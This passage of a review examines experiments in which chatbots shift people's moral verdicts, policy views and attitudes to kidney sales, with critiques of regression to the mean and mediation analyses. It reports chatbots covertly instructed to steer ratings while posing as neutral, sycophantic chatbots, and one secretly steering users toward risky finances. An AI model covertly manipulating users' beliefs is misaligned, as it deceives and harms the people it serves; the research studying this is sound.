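Participants gave each verdict straight after discussing that very dilemma with the chatbot, so they could simply have copied its answer. Copying would produce the pattern that Lyu and colleagues found. Take the woman who starts at 85% and 60%, and suppose that no argument persuades her but that in one dilemma out of three she adopts the outcome-based chatbot's verdict. If the chatbot always rejects the harm in congruent dilemmas and accepts it in incongruent ones, her rejection rates become:

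congruent: 2/3 × 85% + 1/3 × 100% = 90%

incongruent: 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 0% = 40%

These are the same rates as in the worked example, with *U* up to 0.5 and *D* still at 0.8. Copying a purely utilitarian adviser never changes *D*, however often a person does it. If she instead copies a chatbot that rejects every harm, her rates become 90% and 73%, so *D* rises to 0.88 and *U* falls to 0.17. In the second experiment, the rule-based chatbot also raised *D* and lowered *U*. Researchers therefore cannot use the selective effect on one inclination to tell persuasion from deference, though none of this proves that participants copied.

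The follow-up is better evidence, because two weeks later participants had no chatbot to copy and most of the change remained. Lyu and colleagues take this to mean that people had internalised the arguments. But the 20 dilemmas were the same as before, so memory may account for some of it. In their own study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds so that people would be less likely to recognise the cases. Lyu and colleagues describe no such precaution. Dilemmas that participants had never discussed would have been a stronger test, because participants could not have answered them by repeating memorised verdicts.

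The first experiment also had no untreated group to show how much verdicts would have changed anyway. This matters less because Lyu and colleagues did not select people by their first answers, so random changes should largely cancel out in the averages. The two groups also started level and then moved apart, each in its chatbot's direction, which practice with the dilemmas cannot explain. Still, the experiment cannot show exactly how much of each group's change its chatbot caused.

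The control group in the second experiment helps with that, but its members had no discussions. Thinking about reasons can by itself make people more sensitive to moral norms, according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, so some of the rule-based chatbot's effect might come from having a discussion at all. However, the people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot also had discussions, and their deontological inclination did not rise. Discussion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, unless the utilitarian arguments cancelled out its influence. A third chatbot that asked questions without taking a side would have shown whether discussion alone has an effect.

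Participants may also doubt the facts of a dilemma, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may refuse to push the stranger because she doubts that his body would stop a trolley. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch, 2022) reviews evidence that people are less willing to break a moral rule when a dilemma's options and their consequences are implausible. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, answers were likewise more utilitarian when the sacrificial action was plausible (an average of 3.91 against 3.53). That difference appeared in what people said they would do but not in what they judged acceptable. Lyu and colleagues asked for judgments, so the difference may not carry over to their experiments.

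Still, a chatbot could change people's verdicts by changing what they believe about the facts. In one standard dilemma, a soldier at a border crossing only suspects that an approaching person intends to set off a bomb. Kunnari and colleagues found that 57% of their sample rejected shooting in both versions of this dilemma, and they suggest that some people may have found suspicion too weak a reason. If a chatbot convinced someone that the suspicion was sound, she might approve of the shooting without caring more about results or less about killing. Process dissociation would record this as a rise in utilitarian inclination.

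### From dilemmas to policies

In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the effects extended to politics. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. Five would legalise or authorise free choice on abortion, assisted dying, prostitution, the death penalty, and the use of any method, including torture, to interrogate terrorists. The other six would introduce compulsory vaccination, quarantine, organ donation after death, military service, a ban on most private gun ownership, and wider government surveillance. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

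Lyu and colleagues ran a *mediation analysis* on the ratings, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect occurs through some intermediate change. For abortion, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.63 standard deviations compared with the control group. People with a stronger deontological inclination rated the abortion policy lower, by roughly 0.8 points per standard deviation, after allowing for which group they were in and for their utilitarian inclination. Multiplying these two numbers gives the *indirect effect*, a fall of 0.52 points in agreement.

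The rule-based chatbot had negative indirect effects, through deontological inclination, on voting intentions for all 11 policies and on agreement with all but the death penalty. The effects on agreement ranged from −0.22 for quarantine, assisted dying and gun restrictions to −0.52 for abortion. Some were barely distinguishable from zero. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect through utilitarian inclination on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who judge policies by their results can still disagree about what they will be.

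Only the first link in this chain rests on random assignment. The second is a correlation between people's scores and their political views, which other differences between people could produce. Kunnari and colleagues note, for example, that more religious people tend to score higher on *D*. If religious people also tend to oppose abortion, *D* will correlate with opposition to abortion even if raising someone's *D* would not change her view. The chatbot did not make anyone more religious, but the calculation assumes that its effect on *D* has the same political consequences as a lifelong difference between people.

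The scores are also poor measures of individuals. Kunnari and colleagues repeatedly split the dilemmas in half and compared each person's scores on the two halves. They estimated a reliability of only about 0.3 for both *U* and *D*, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Such errors tend to cancel out in group averages, so they have little effect on the main results. They matter more for the second link in a mediation analysis, which depends on differences between individuals.

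A more direct test would compare the average policy ratings of the randomly assigned groups. An indirect effect can exist even if those averages are equal, because the chatbot may also influence people in another way that offsets it. Lyu and colleagues base their conclusions on the indirect effects, which do not establish that talking to the rule-based chatbot changed how people would vote overall.

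Lyu and colleagues also argue that the chatbots influenced political views without discussing politics. But Conway and Gawronski's original dilemmas include cases about abortion, torture and a vaccine. If Lyu and colleagues used the same cases, some participants had just heard a chatbot argue about abortion when they rated the abortion policy. The indirect effects on agreement were largest for abortion and compulsory vaccination, although the effect for compulsory organ donation was nearly as large.

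The rule-based chatbot's indirect effects were in the same direction for very different policies. Lyu and colleagues think that a stronger deontological inclination makes people wary of doing anything that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave existing policy alone. But *D* may itself partly measure that wariness. Gawronski and Ng point out that following the rule in these dilemmas always means doing nothing, so *D* mixes respect for moral norms with a general preference for inaction. To separate the two, researchers need dilemmas in which following a norm requires action. Gawronski and Ng give the example of a man about to fall from the footbridge, whose body would stop the trolley and save five people. Someone who feels a duty to save his life would grab his arm, while someone who simply prefers not to act would let him fall.

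This preference for inaction may itself be a moral rule. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, accept that consistent inaction fits the norm "first, do no harm", but they insist that it differs from respecting duties both to refrain and to help. The policy results look more like inaction. A stronger rule against killing should turn people against the death penalty in particular, yet the indirect effect on agreement with the death penalty was the smallest and could be due to chance. Every proposal was also for a new policy, so participants who had only become more cautious would have answered "no" throughout. Wording some proposals as repeals would help distinguish these explanations. If the rule-based chatbot also made people less willing to abolish an existing death penalty, it would have made them more cautious about change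 rather than more opposed to killing.

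## Judgments of everyday wrongs

Most people have a view on a boss who favours his relatives, but few will ever have to decide whether to kill one stranger to save five. People are also more likely to ask a chatbot about ordinary conduct than about such dilemmas. Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change how people judge others' misconduct. Landes and colleagues tested chatbot advice on choices between self-interest and helping someone else.

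### Ratings argued up and down

Teng and colleagues used short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a judge taking on a friend's criminal case or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They first had 42 people rate 80 such cases, then kept the eight whose immorality and confidence ratings were closest to the average. All eight averaged between 4.5 and 5 on the nine-point immorality scale, and people were only moderately confident in their ratings. The experiment therefore tested fairly loosely held judgments, the kind Haidt would expect to change.

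Participants rated all eight cases before and after talking with a chatbot, but the chatbot argued about only four of them. For the other four, it chatted with participants about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The chatbot had hidden instructions to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" while pushing ratings in a particular direction. It argued high ratings down by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the damage could be undone. It argued low ratings up by stressing foreseeable harm, the duties of the wrongdoer's role and the number of people affected. If a rating was exactly 5, the midpoint, it chose a direction at random. It mostly asked questions, and it was not allowed to reveal which way it was pushing.

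Two weeks later, 47 people rated the cases again. Only 26 of them had heard arguments for strictness, because the other 21 had rated all four cases they discussed at 5 or higher. The table shows the average immorality ratings.

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argument for leniency | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
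| Harmless chat | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Argument for leniency, everyone | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat, everyone | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Neither kind of argument moved the average rating across the midpoint of the scale. For the 26 people who heard both kinds, Teng and colleagues report immediate effects of *d* = 1.58 for strictness and 0.74 for leniency. Dividing the same changes by the pooled spread of the ratings before and after gives about 0.95, still a large effect, and 0.45, a medium one.

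Punishment ratings moved less consistently. After arguments for leniency, the punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then to 6.23, which could be chance. After arguments for strictness, it rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, and only the rise over the full two weeks was statistically significant. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot mainly affected the judgment it targeted. But a one-point rise does not suggest that views on punishment held firm, and 26 people are too few to show that punishment ratings move less than immorality ratings.

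### How much of the change the chatbot caused

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also where regression to the mean takes extreme ratings.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed how closely regression to the mean can resemble real influence. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, they told the student that the screen was displaying other students' average rating, but that she would not be able to see it. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. In a standard analysis, their ratings had moved towards the group's, which none of them had seen. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces that had received similar first ratings. Experiments of this type can still detect real influence if they include a suitable control group. Schnuerch,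 Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, added one and found both regression and genuine conformity.

Teng and colleagues' main comparison pools high and low control ratings, so it cannot rule out regression to the mean. A better test in their supplement splits the control cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed detectably over five minutes of harmless chat, while the ratings that the chatbot argued about did. Regression is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate shift, although only about 23 people contributed to the comparison for strictness.

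The two-week result is much less secure. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings fell significantly in control cases that had started above 5, which nobody had argued about (p = 0.005). Teng and colleagues attribute this fall to regression. The ratings that the chatbot had argued down did not fall significantly further, and they take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings fell while the others did not change, the gap that the chatbot had opened was closing. Teng and colleagues do not report the comparison needed to show how much of the gap remained, which is between the total change from first rating to follow-up in argued cases and in equally extreme control cases.

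The formula for regression to the mean gives a rough estimate of how much ratings would have changed without any argument. The people who returned gave an average first rating of 6.06. If ratings of everyday wrongs are as stable as those in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study (*r* = 0.66), cases that started at 7.48 should fall to about 7.0, and cases that started at 3.19 should rise to about 4.2. The actual averages after two weeks were 6.81 and 4.67. On these assumptions, regression explains about two-thirds of each change, leaving roughly 0.2 points for the arguments for leniency and 0.5 for the arguments for strictness. The true shares could be quite different, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured stability on sacrificial dilemmas.

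Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. They base this on a larger *d* at the follow-up, but their tests found no difference between the ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later (p > 0.999 in both directions). When *d* is calculated with the pooled spread, the effect of arguing for strictness is about 0.95 both times. The ratings did move slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but regression would also produce that.

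They also suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within three days. That comparison would need a more reliable estimate of how much of the chatbot's effect remained.

A further problem also affects the immediate result. Any discussion that raises considerations on both sides might moderate an extreme rating, and the control chats never touched on the case, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being argued with from the effect of talking the case over. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that discussed the case without taking a side would have helped.

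### Choices between self-interest and helping others

Landes and colleagues avoided the problem with regression by randomizing the direction of the advice. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants in the UK used a slider to show what the person should do, from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one.

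In the first study, 189 people judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but Landes and colleagues told some participants it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice. The named source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

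The second study tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. Each of the 490 participants judged one of two dilemmas, which Landes and colleagues had chosen partly because advice had shifted people's judgments of them in the first study. Participants then used an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle idle teammates in a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and participants judged it again. The table gives the average changes implied by Landes and colleagues' statistical model, with positive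 numbers for moves towards altruism.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

Selfish advice worked just as well when it came from a chatbot that had produced nonsense a few minutes earlier, although participants rated that chatbot as less trustworthy and said they were less willing to follow its advice. The estimates are imprecise, so the study could have missed a difference of several points between the two versions of the chatbot.

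In the third study, 663 people used the helpful version, which then recommended the selfish option to everyone. One group read the same reasons as before, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the text equally long. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated if they sell for too little.

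A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons had no detectably greater effect. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, towards altruism. As in Hong Kong, the average verdict did not change sides. People who read good reasons or none went from 25.3 to 16.9, which still favoured keeping the promise.

### Deference or conviction

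Landes and colleagues wanted to know why the advice worked, and they distinguish deference from being convinced by reasons. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases are deferring to physicists. But suppose a friend advises against a flashy mountain bike, pointing out that the buyer only needs it for five flat, paved miles to work. The buyer is convinced by reasons, because she can see for herself that the bike would be slow and uncomfortable, whether or not the friend knows anything about bikes. The two can also mix, as when she gives some weight to the argument and some to the friend's good judgment.

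Whether people weigh a chatbot's reasons or simply defer to it matters for moral advice, because weighing the reasons may help them understand the question better, while deferring may make them depend on the adviser. It also affects how far a change of mind spreads. Someone who understands why a promise to an uncle can give way to a better offer could apply the same reasoning to other promises, but someone who took the chatbot's word for it has learned only the answer to that case.

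Landes and colleagues reasoned that if people defer, they should follow a credible adviser more than a poor one, and a bare recommendation should sway them as much as one with reasons. They found evidence of the second pattern but not the first. They conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time, accepting a recommendation that seems good enough and rejecting one with an obvious flaw.

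That conclusion depends on good reasons adding nothing, which the third study does not establish. Judgments fell by an average of 8.4 points across the group given good reasons and the group given none. The group without reasons fell by 6.9, so the group with good reasons must have fallen by about 10. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the advice.

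Participants may also have supplied the reasons themselves. Anyone can see the case for taking $300 instead of $200, and the "no reasons" text repeated both prices. A bare recommendation might prompt someone to take that case more seriously, and she would then be responding to a reason the chatbot never stated. To test this, researchers would need dilemmas where participants would not think of the good reasons on their own.

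Alternatively, the recommendation may work as permission. Someone who would like the extra $100 may only need to hear that taking it is acceptable. This would explain why a chatbot with a terrible record was as effective as one with a good record, since permission does not require expertise. It would also fit the larger effect of selfish advice in the second study. However, if people in that study started well towards the altruistic end, as they did in the third, they had more room to move towards selfishness.

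The absurd reasons backfired, which shows that participants read the text before responding. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this, and they advise caution about the result. Some participants may have thought the researchers were testing whether they would follow nonsense. Reasons that sound plausible but contain a mistake would be a more useful test, because a real chatbot is more likely to produce them.

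Krügel and colleagues likewise found that advice without reasons worked as well as advice with reasons on the footbridge case. The two sets of experiments are good evidence that short moral advice can work without stated reasons. They do not show that people were relying on the adviser's authority, and people's indifference to the adviser's identity and record is evidence against that explanation.

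### Whether people notice the influence

Teng and colleagues did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. They conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because participants found the arguing chatbot and the harmless one equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that someone is arguing with her and still enjoy the conversation, and it is unclear what it means to find a chat about cats and dogs convincing.

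Landes and colleagues asked participants whether AdviceAI had affected their answers, and they mostly reported that it had not. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but their judgments did not change detectably more. As with Krügel and colleagues' participants, self-reports were a poor guide to how much the advice had influenced people.

Research on other kinds of AI influence has measured awareness more directly. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) gave 2,582 people biased suggestions while they wrote about public questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and most did not realise they were biased.

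People can also miss bias in a conversation about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Compared with people who talked to the critical chatbot, those who talked to the approving one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The two groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than approval making them surer.

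Knowing about the bias does not necessarily protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the conversations about personal conflicts with 2,610 people and an approving chatbot. Some participants saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not detectably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The results are still compatible with a small reduction in self-rated rightness, of up to about *d* = 0.2.

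More specific warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful goal, such as taking big risks with their money. About half of them saw flags on manipulative replies during the conversation, and could open a flagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no flags.

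These labels pointed to the sentences to distrust, whereas a general warning leaves users to find them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for why "Sponsored" labels may do little for shoppers: they show that a product is sponsored but not how the chatbot is arguing for it. But some general warnings have an effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT became less persuasive about economic policy when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. That warning gave them a reason to resist the chatbot's whole side of the argument, whereas to heed a warning about flattery, people have to doubt a verdict they would like to believe.

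Nobody has tested how detailed labels affect moral verdicts, and nobody could yet provide them to ordinary users. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the manipulative chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real manipulator would keep hidden. When they had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it hardly agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

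## Sacred values: selling kidneys and trading land for peace

In Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma, participants used a slider to weigh a promise to an uncle against an extra $100. People refuse to make such trade-offs with a sacred value, and often resent being asked. Psychologists have mostly studied these refusals by proposing hypothetical deals. One chatbot experiment, on the sale of kidneys, comes close to testing whether argument can overcome them.

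### Why the offer itself offends

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains these refusals by what is being exchanged. A *routine trade-off* exchanges ordinary goods, such as money for a house. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against a hospital's budget. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

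On this account, people reject taboo trade-offs because making the comparison damages the value. A father who works out what price he would accept for his daughter has failed her as a father, even if he turns down every offer. The theory predicts *moral outrage* at anyone who considers such a trade. People will think that person cruel or crazy, get angry and want to punish them. It also predicts *moral cleansing*, in which people who have only thought about the trade do something to reaffirm the value.

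To test this, Tetlock and colleagues had 228 people judge Robert, a fictional hospital director. In one version, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In another, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that he decided quickly and easily, and others that he thought long and hard. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

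| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the $1 million | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Keeps the $1 million for the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chooses between two boys | 4.4 | 3.2 |

People thought better of Robert for taking a long time to decide when he had to choose between two lives, but worse of him when he was weighing a life against money, even if he then saved the boy. If people judge their own thoughts in the same way, a chatbot that keeps someone talking about a taboo trade should meet growing resistance.

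People differ over which trades they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling human organs, votes, adoption rights and other things that American law banned from sale. These sales provoked more outrage than routine purchases (4.5 against 2.7), but libertarians barely reacted to them. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had first read the list of taboo trades, as the cleansing prediction implies. The groups were small, with only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists.

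### How people come to accept a taboo trade

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people's outrage at a taboo trade often fades, and they go along with it, once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Robert, for instance, might say that the $1 million would hire surgeons who could save three other children. This presents the same decision as a choice between the boy's life and other children's lives, rather than between his life and money.

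Another approach is to change the proposal until people's objections no longer apply. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a survey by Tetlock in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoption. They complained that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. When Tetlock asked whether they would still object if the poor received vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income, and every alternative to a market had failed, 60% said they would.

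The people who dropped their objection may not have changed their moral views. Someone who opposes kidney sales only because they exploit the poor can consistently accept a market that doesn't exploit them. Those who still objected may have been morally dumbfounded, like Haidt's participants, or may have doubted that vouchers and a guaranteed income would protect the poor.

### A chatbot's case for selling kidneys

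In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) tested whether a chatbot could make Americans more favourable to a legal kidney market. Sheen chose the topic partly because experts and the public disagree about it. In surveys cited in the thesis, about 80% of economists supported the idea, compared with only 44% of the public. Participants rated their attitude to a society where people can legally buy and sell kidneys, from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for).

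Sheen then randomly assigned them to one of five groups. In four, participants stated their view and exchanged a few messages with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each group's chatbot argued in a different style:

- The utilitarian chatbot pointed to the patients whom a larger supply of kidneys would save.
- The deontological one argued that people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies.
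- The emotional one asked participants to imagine the despair of waiting for a transplant.
- The narrative one told a story about Leila, a young woman with kidney failure in a mountain village.

The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their position. Both tasks took about four minutes. After a short personality questionnaire, everyone rated kidney markets again. Sheen excluded 35 people who typed gibberish or otherwise didn't take part properly, which left 632. The table compares the change in the four chatbot groups, taken together, with the change in the control group.

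| Time of rating | People who answered | Effect compared with control (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 632 | 0.42 |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 (could be chance) |

Immediately after the conversation, ratings had risen by just over half a point on average in the chatbot groups and had barely moved in the control group. After eighteen weeks, the average had gone from 3.95 to 4.27 among chatbot participants still in the study and from 3.61 to 3.57 in the control group, and the difference between those two changes could be chance. Sheen concludes that the change lasted because the chatbot participants' rise was more than chance would explain, but the proper comparison is with the control group.

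That does not show that the effect had disappeared. The difference at eighteen weeks was 0.36 points, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the effect could have vanished or hardly faded. The decline looks steeper in *d* than in points because the changes in people's ratings vary more after four months than after a few minutes. The test statistic also implies a *d* of about 0.18 at eighteen weeks, not 0.13. Nearly half the participants had dropped out by then. Sheen argues that this probably made the effect look smaller, but nobody knows how the missing people would have answered.

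The style of argument made little difference. Ratings rose by 0.65 points after utilitarian arguments and 0.45 after deontological ones, a gap that could easily be chance. After seven weeks, the before-and-after effect was 0.22 for narrative arguments, 0.19 for utilitarian ones and 0.18 for emotional ones. Sheen reports that only the narrative arguments still worked, but their effect fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other two just outside it. That small difference is not evidence that the effects of narrative arguments last longer.

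Sheen's second study used the newer GPT-4o and had 867 participants discuss either kidney markets or free trade with it. This time, the chatbot connected its arguments to the political parties. It again changed attitudes immediately (*d* = 0.36 compared with control), but a week later the difference had fallen to 0.13 and could have been due to chance. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed slightly more, but remembering the argument more accurately made no difference. The content of the argument may therefore have mattered less than the experience of the conversation.

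### Whether these participants held a sacred value

Tetlock's theory predicts that people will resist a proposal to allow kidney sales, and that thinking for longer will strengthen their resistance. Sheen found that opinion moved towards the proposal instead. The obvious explanation is that many participants did not regard kidney sales as taboo. Sheen asked how much they favoured the proposal, but did not ask whether any benefit could justify a market, and did not measure their moral conviction. A rating of 1 could come from someone who would never accept kidney sales or from someone who thinks they are a very bad policy.

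The averages cannot settle this, because a group's average can rise even if nobody with a sacred value changes their rating. Suppose 40% of a group refuse to consider kidney sales on any terms and rate them 1, while the other 60% give an average rating of 6. The overall average is 4. If the chatbot raises the second set's ratings by 0.95 points and leaves the first set's unchanged, the overall average rises by 0.57, about as much as in Sheen's study.

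Attitudes to free trade and to kidney sales changed by about the same amount after the chatbot conversations. This comparison is an indirect check on whether opposition to kidney sales was widely sacred. If it was, the chatbot should have had more trouble changing views on kidney sales than on tariffs, which are ordinary economic policy. Sheen expected it to have less trouble, thinking that most people had never considered kidney markets and would have weaker views on them. With over 570 people in the chatbot groups, Sheen would probably have noticed a large difference in either direction. However, average ratings of the two policies were far apart, so people may not have had equal room to change their ratings of both.

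The chatbot may also have led participants to see the trade as a way to save patients who might die under a ban, rather than as an exchange of organs for money. All four example conversations in the thesis mention patients whom a market could save, including the one that argues from bodily freedom. Tetlock argues that people come to accept taboo trades through this kind of reframing, so the result could fit his theory even if some participants did hold a sacred value.

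In the same example conversations, the user eventually objects that buying and selling kidneys "just seems immoral and inhumane". The utilitarian chatbot replies by citing safeguards against coercion and the benefits of shorter waiting lists. It never answers the main objection of someone with a sacred value, which is that selling an organ is wrong in itself.

Researchers can identify such people in advance. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, used a questionnaire that measures whether a person treats a value as sacred. They argue that sacred values can make a decision easier, because someone who rules out a trade has nothing to weigh. If so, Krügel and colleagues' idea that people follow advice to escape an unpleasant choice would not apply here, because someone who has already ruled out one option has no such choice to escape.

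### When "never" turns out to have exceptions

Even people who say they would refuse every trade may not mean it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that many such people had not tried to think of a large enough benefit. They asked 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. The students called 57% of the acts unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". The figure was 64% for doctors taking dying patients' organs without consent.

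An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these acts acceptable. They thought of an exception for about half of their absolute answers, but gave up only 10% of those answers. When Baron and Leshner repeated the exercise online with 44 people, participants gave up 40% of the absolute answers for which they had thought of an exception and only 5% of the others.

In a further experiment with 63 people, participants who looked for exceptions to half of the items gave fewer absolute answers on those items, with the share falling from 48% to 34%. On the other items, the share went from 46% to 47%, so thinking of an exception to one rule did not make people doubt the rest.

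In most of the exceptions, people traded like for like, such as one species for several others. Tetlock calls these tragic trade-offs rather than taboo ones. In 16 cases, someone wrote down an exception but then said again that the act was unacceptable whatever the benefits.

Absolute answers also weakened when the harm became unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause deaths or extinctions. Some participants said they would accept it only if there was no harm at all. These participants still approved it in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with about 8% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

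Baron and Leshner describe these values as "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results show that "never" often means "hardly ever", but most absolute answers did not change after a single challenge. People also give up little by admitting an exception. Someone who would cut down a forest to cure cancer can still protect it from a furniture company, and Baron and Leshner acknowledge that a value may remain very strong after a person stops calling it absolute.

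A chatbot might change more answers than these challenges did. Baron and Leshner's participants had to come up with their own exceptions, and those who couldn't think of one rarely changed their answer. A chatbot could suggest a new exception each time someone rejected the last, though people might not accept its examples as readily as their own.

### Land, return and Jerusalem

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All three groups had more to lose by changing an answer than a student answering questions about tuna and dolphins, because their own homes, claims and safety depended on the question.

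Everyone in these experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but only some were *absolutists*, who ruled them out however much their people would gain. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees. Ginges and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the settlers' versions were:

- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, Palestinians get a state, and Israel takes in no refugees.
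- **Deal with money:** the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** the same as the basic deal, and Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Offering money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The same pattern appeared among the refugees and among the students, who considered a deal that gave each Palestinian family $1,000 a year in return for giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.

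Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The concession to the settlers brought them no material gain, since Israel would take in no refugees under any version of the deal. But with it, the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response were a quarter of those under the basic deal. A symbolic concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, and the odds of joy at news of a suicide attack among the refugees. Participants did not seem to think these deals were more likely to work, so the concessions probably did not reduce hostility by making peace look more achievable.

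These deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would accept a deal. An absolutist who was less angry about giving up land may still have considered it sacred. The average fall in settlers' support for violence was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the fall in intense support was clearer.

The contrast with Baron and Leshner's results has led to a dispute about what sacred values are. Some researchers call them "pseudo-sacred" because people trade them when enough is at stake. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, point out that much of this research relied on American college students who volunteered, whereas the surveys in Israel and the Palestinian territories used random samples. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, adds that people in real conflicts do fight and die for sacred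 values, rather than merely say they would.

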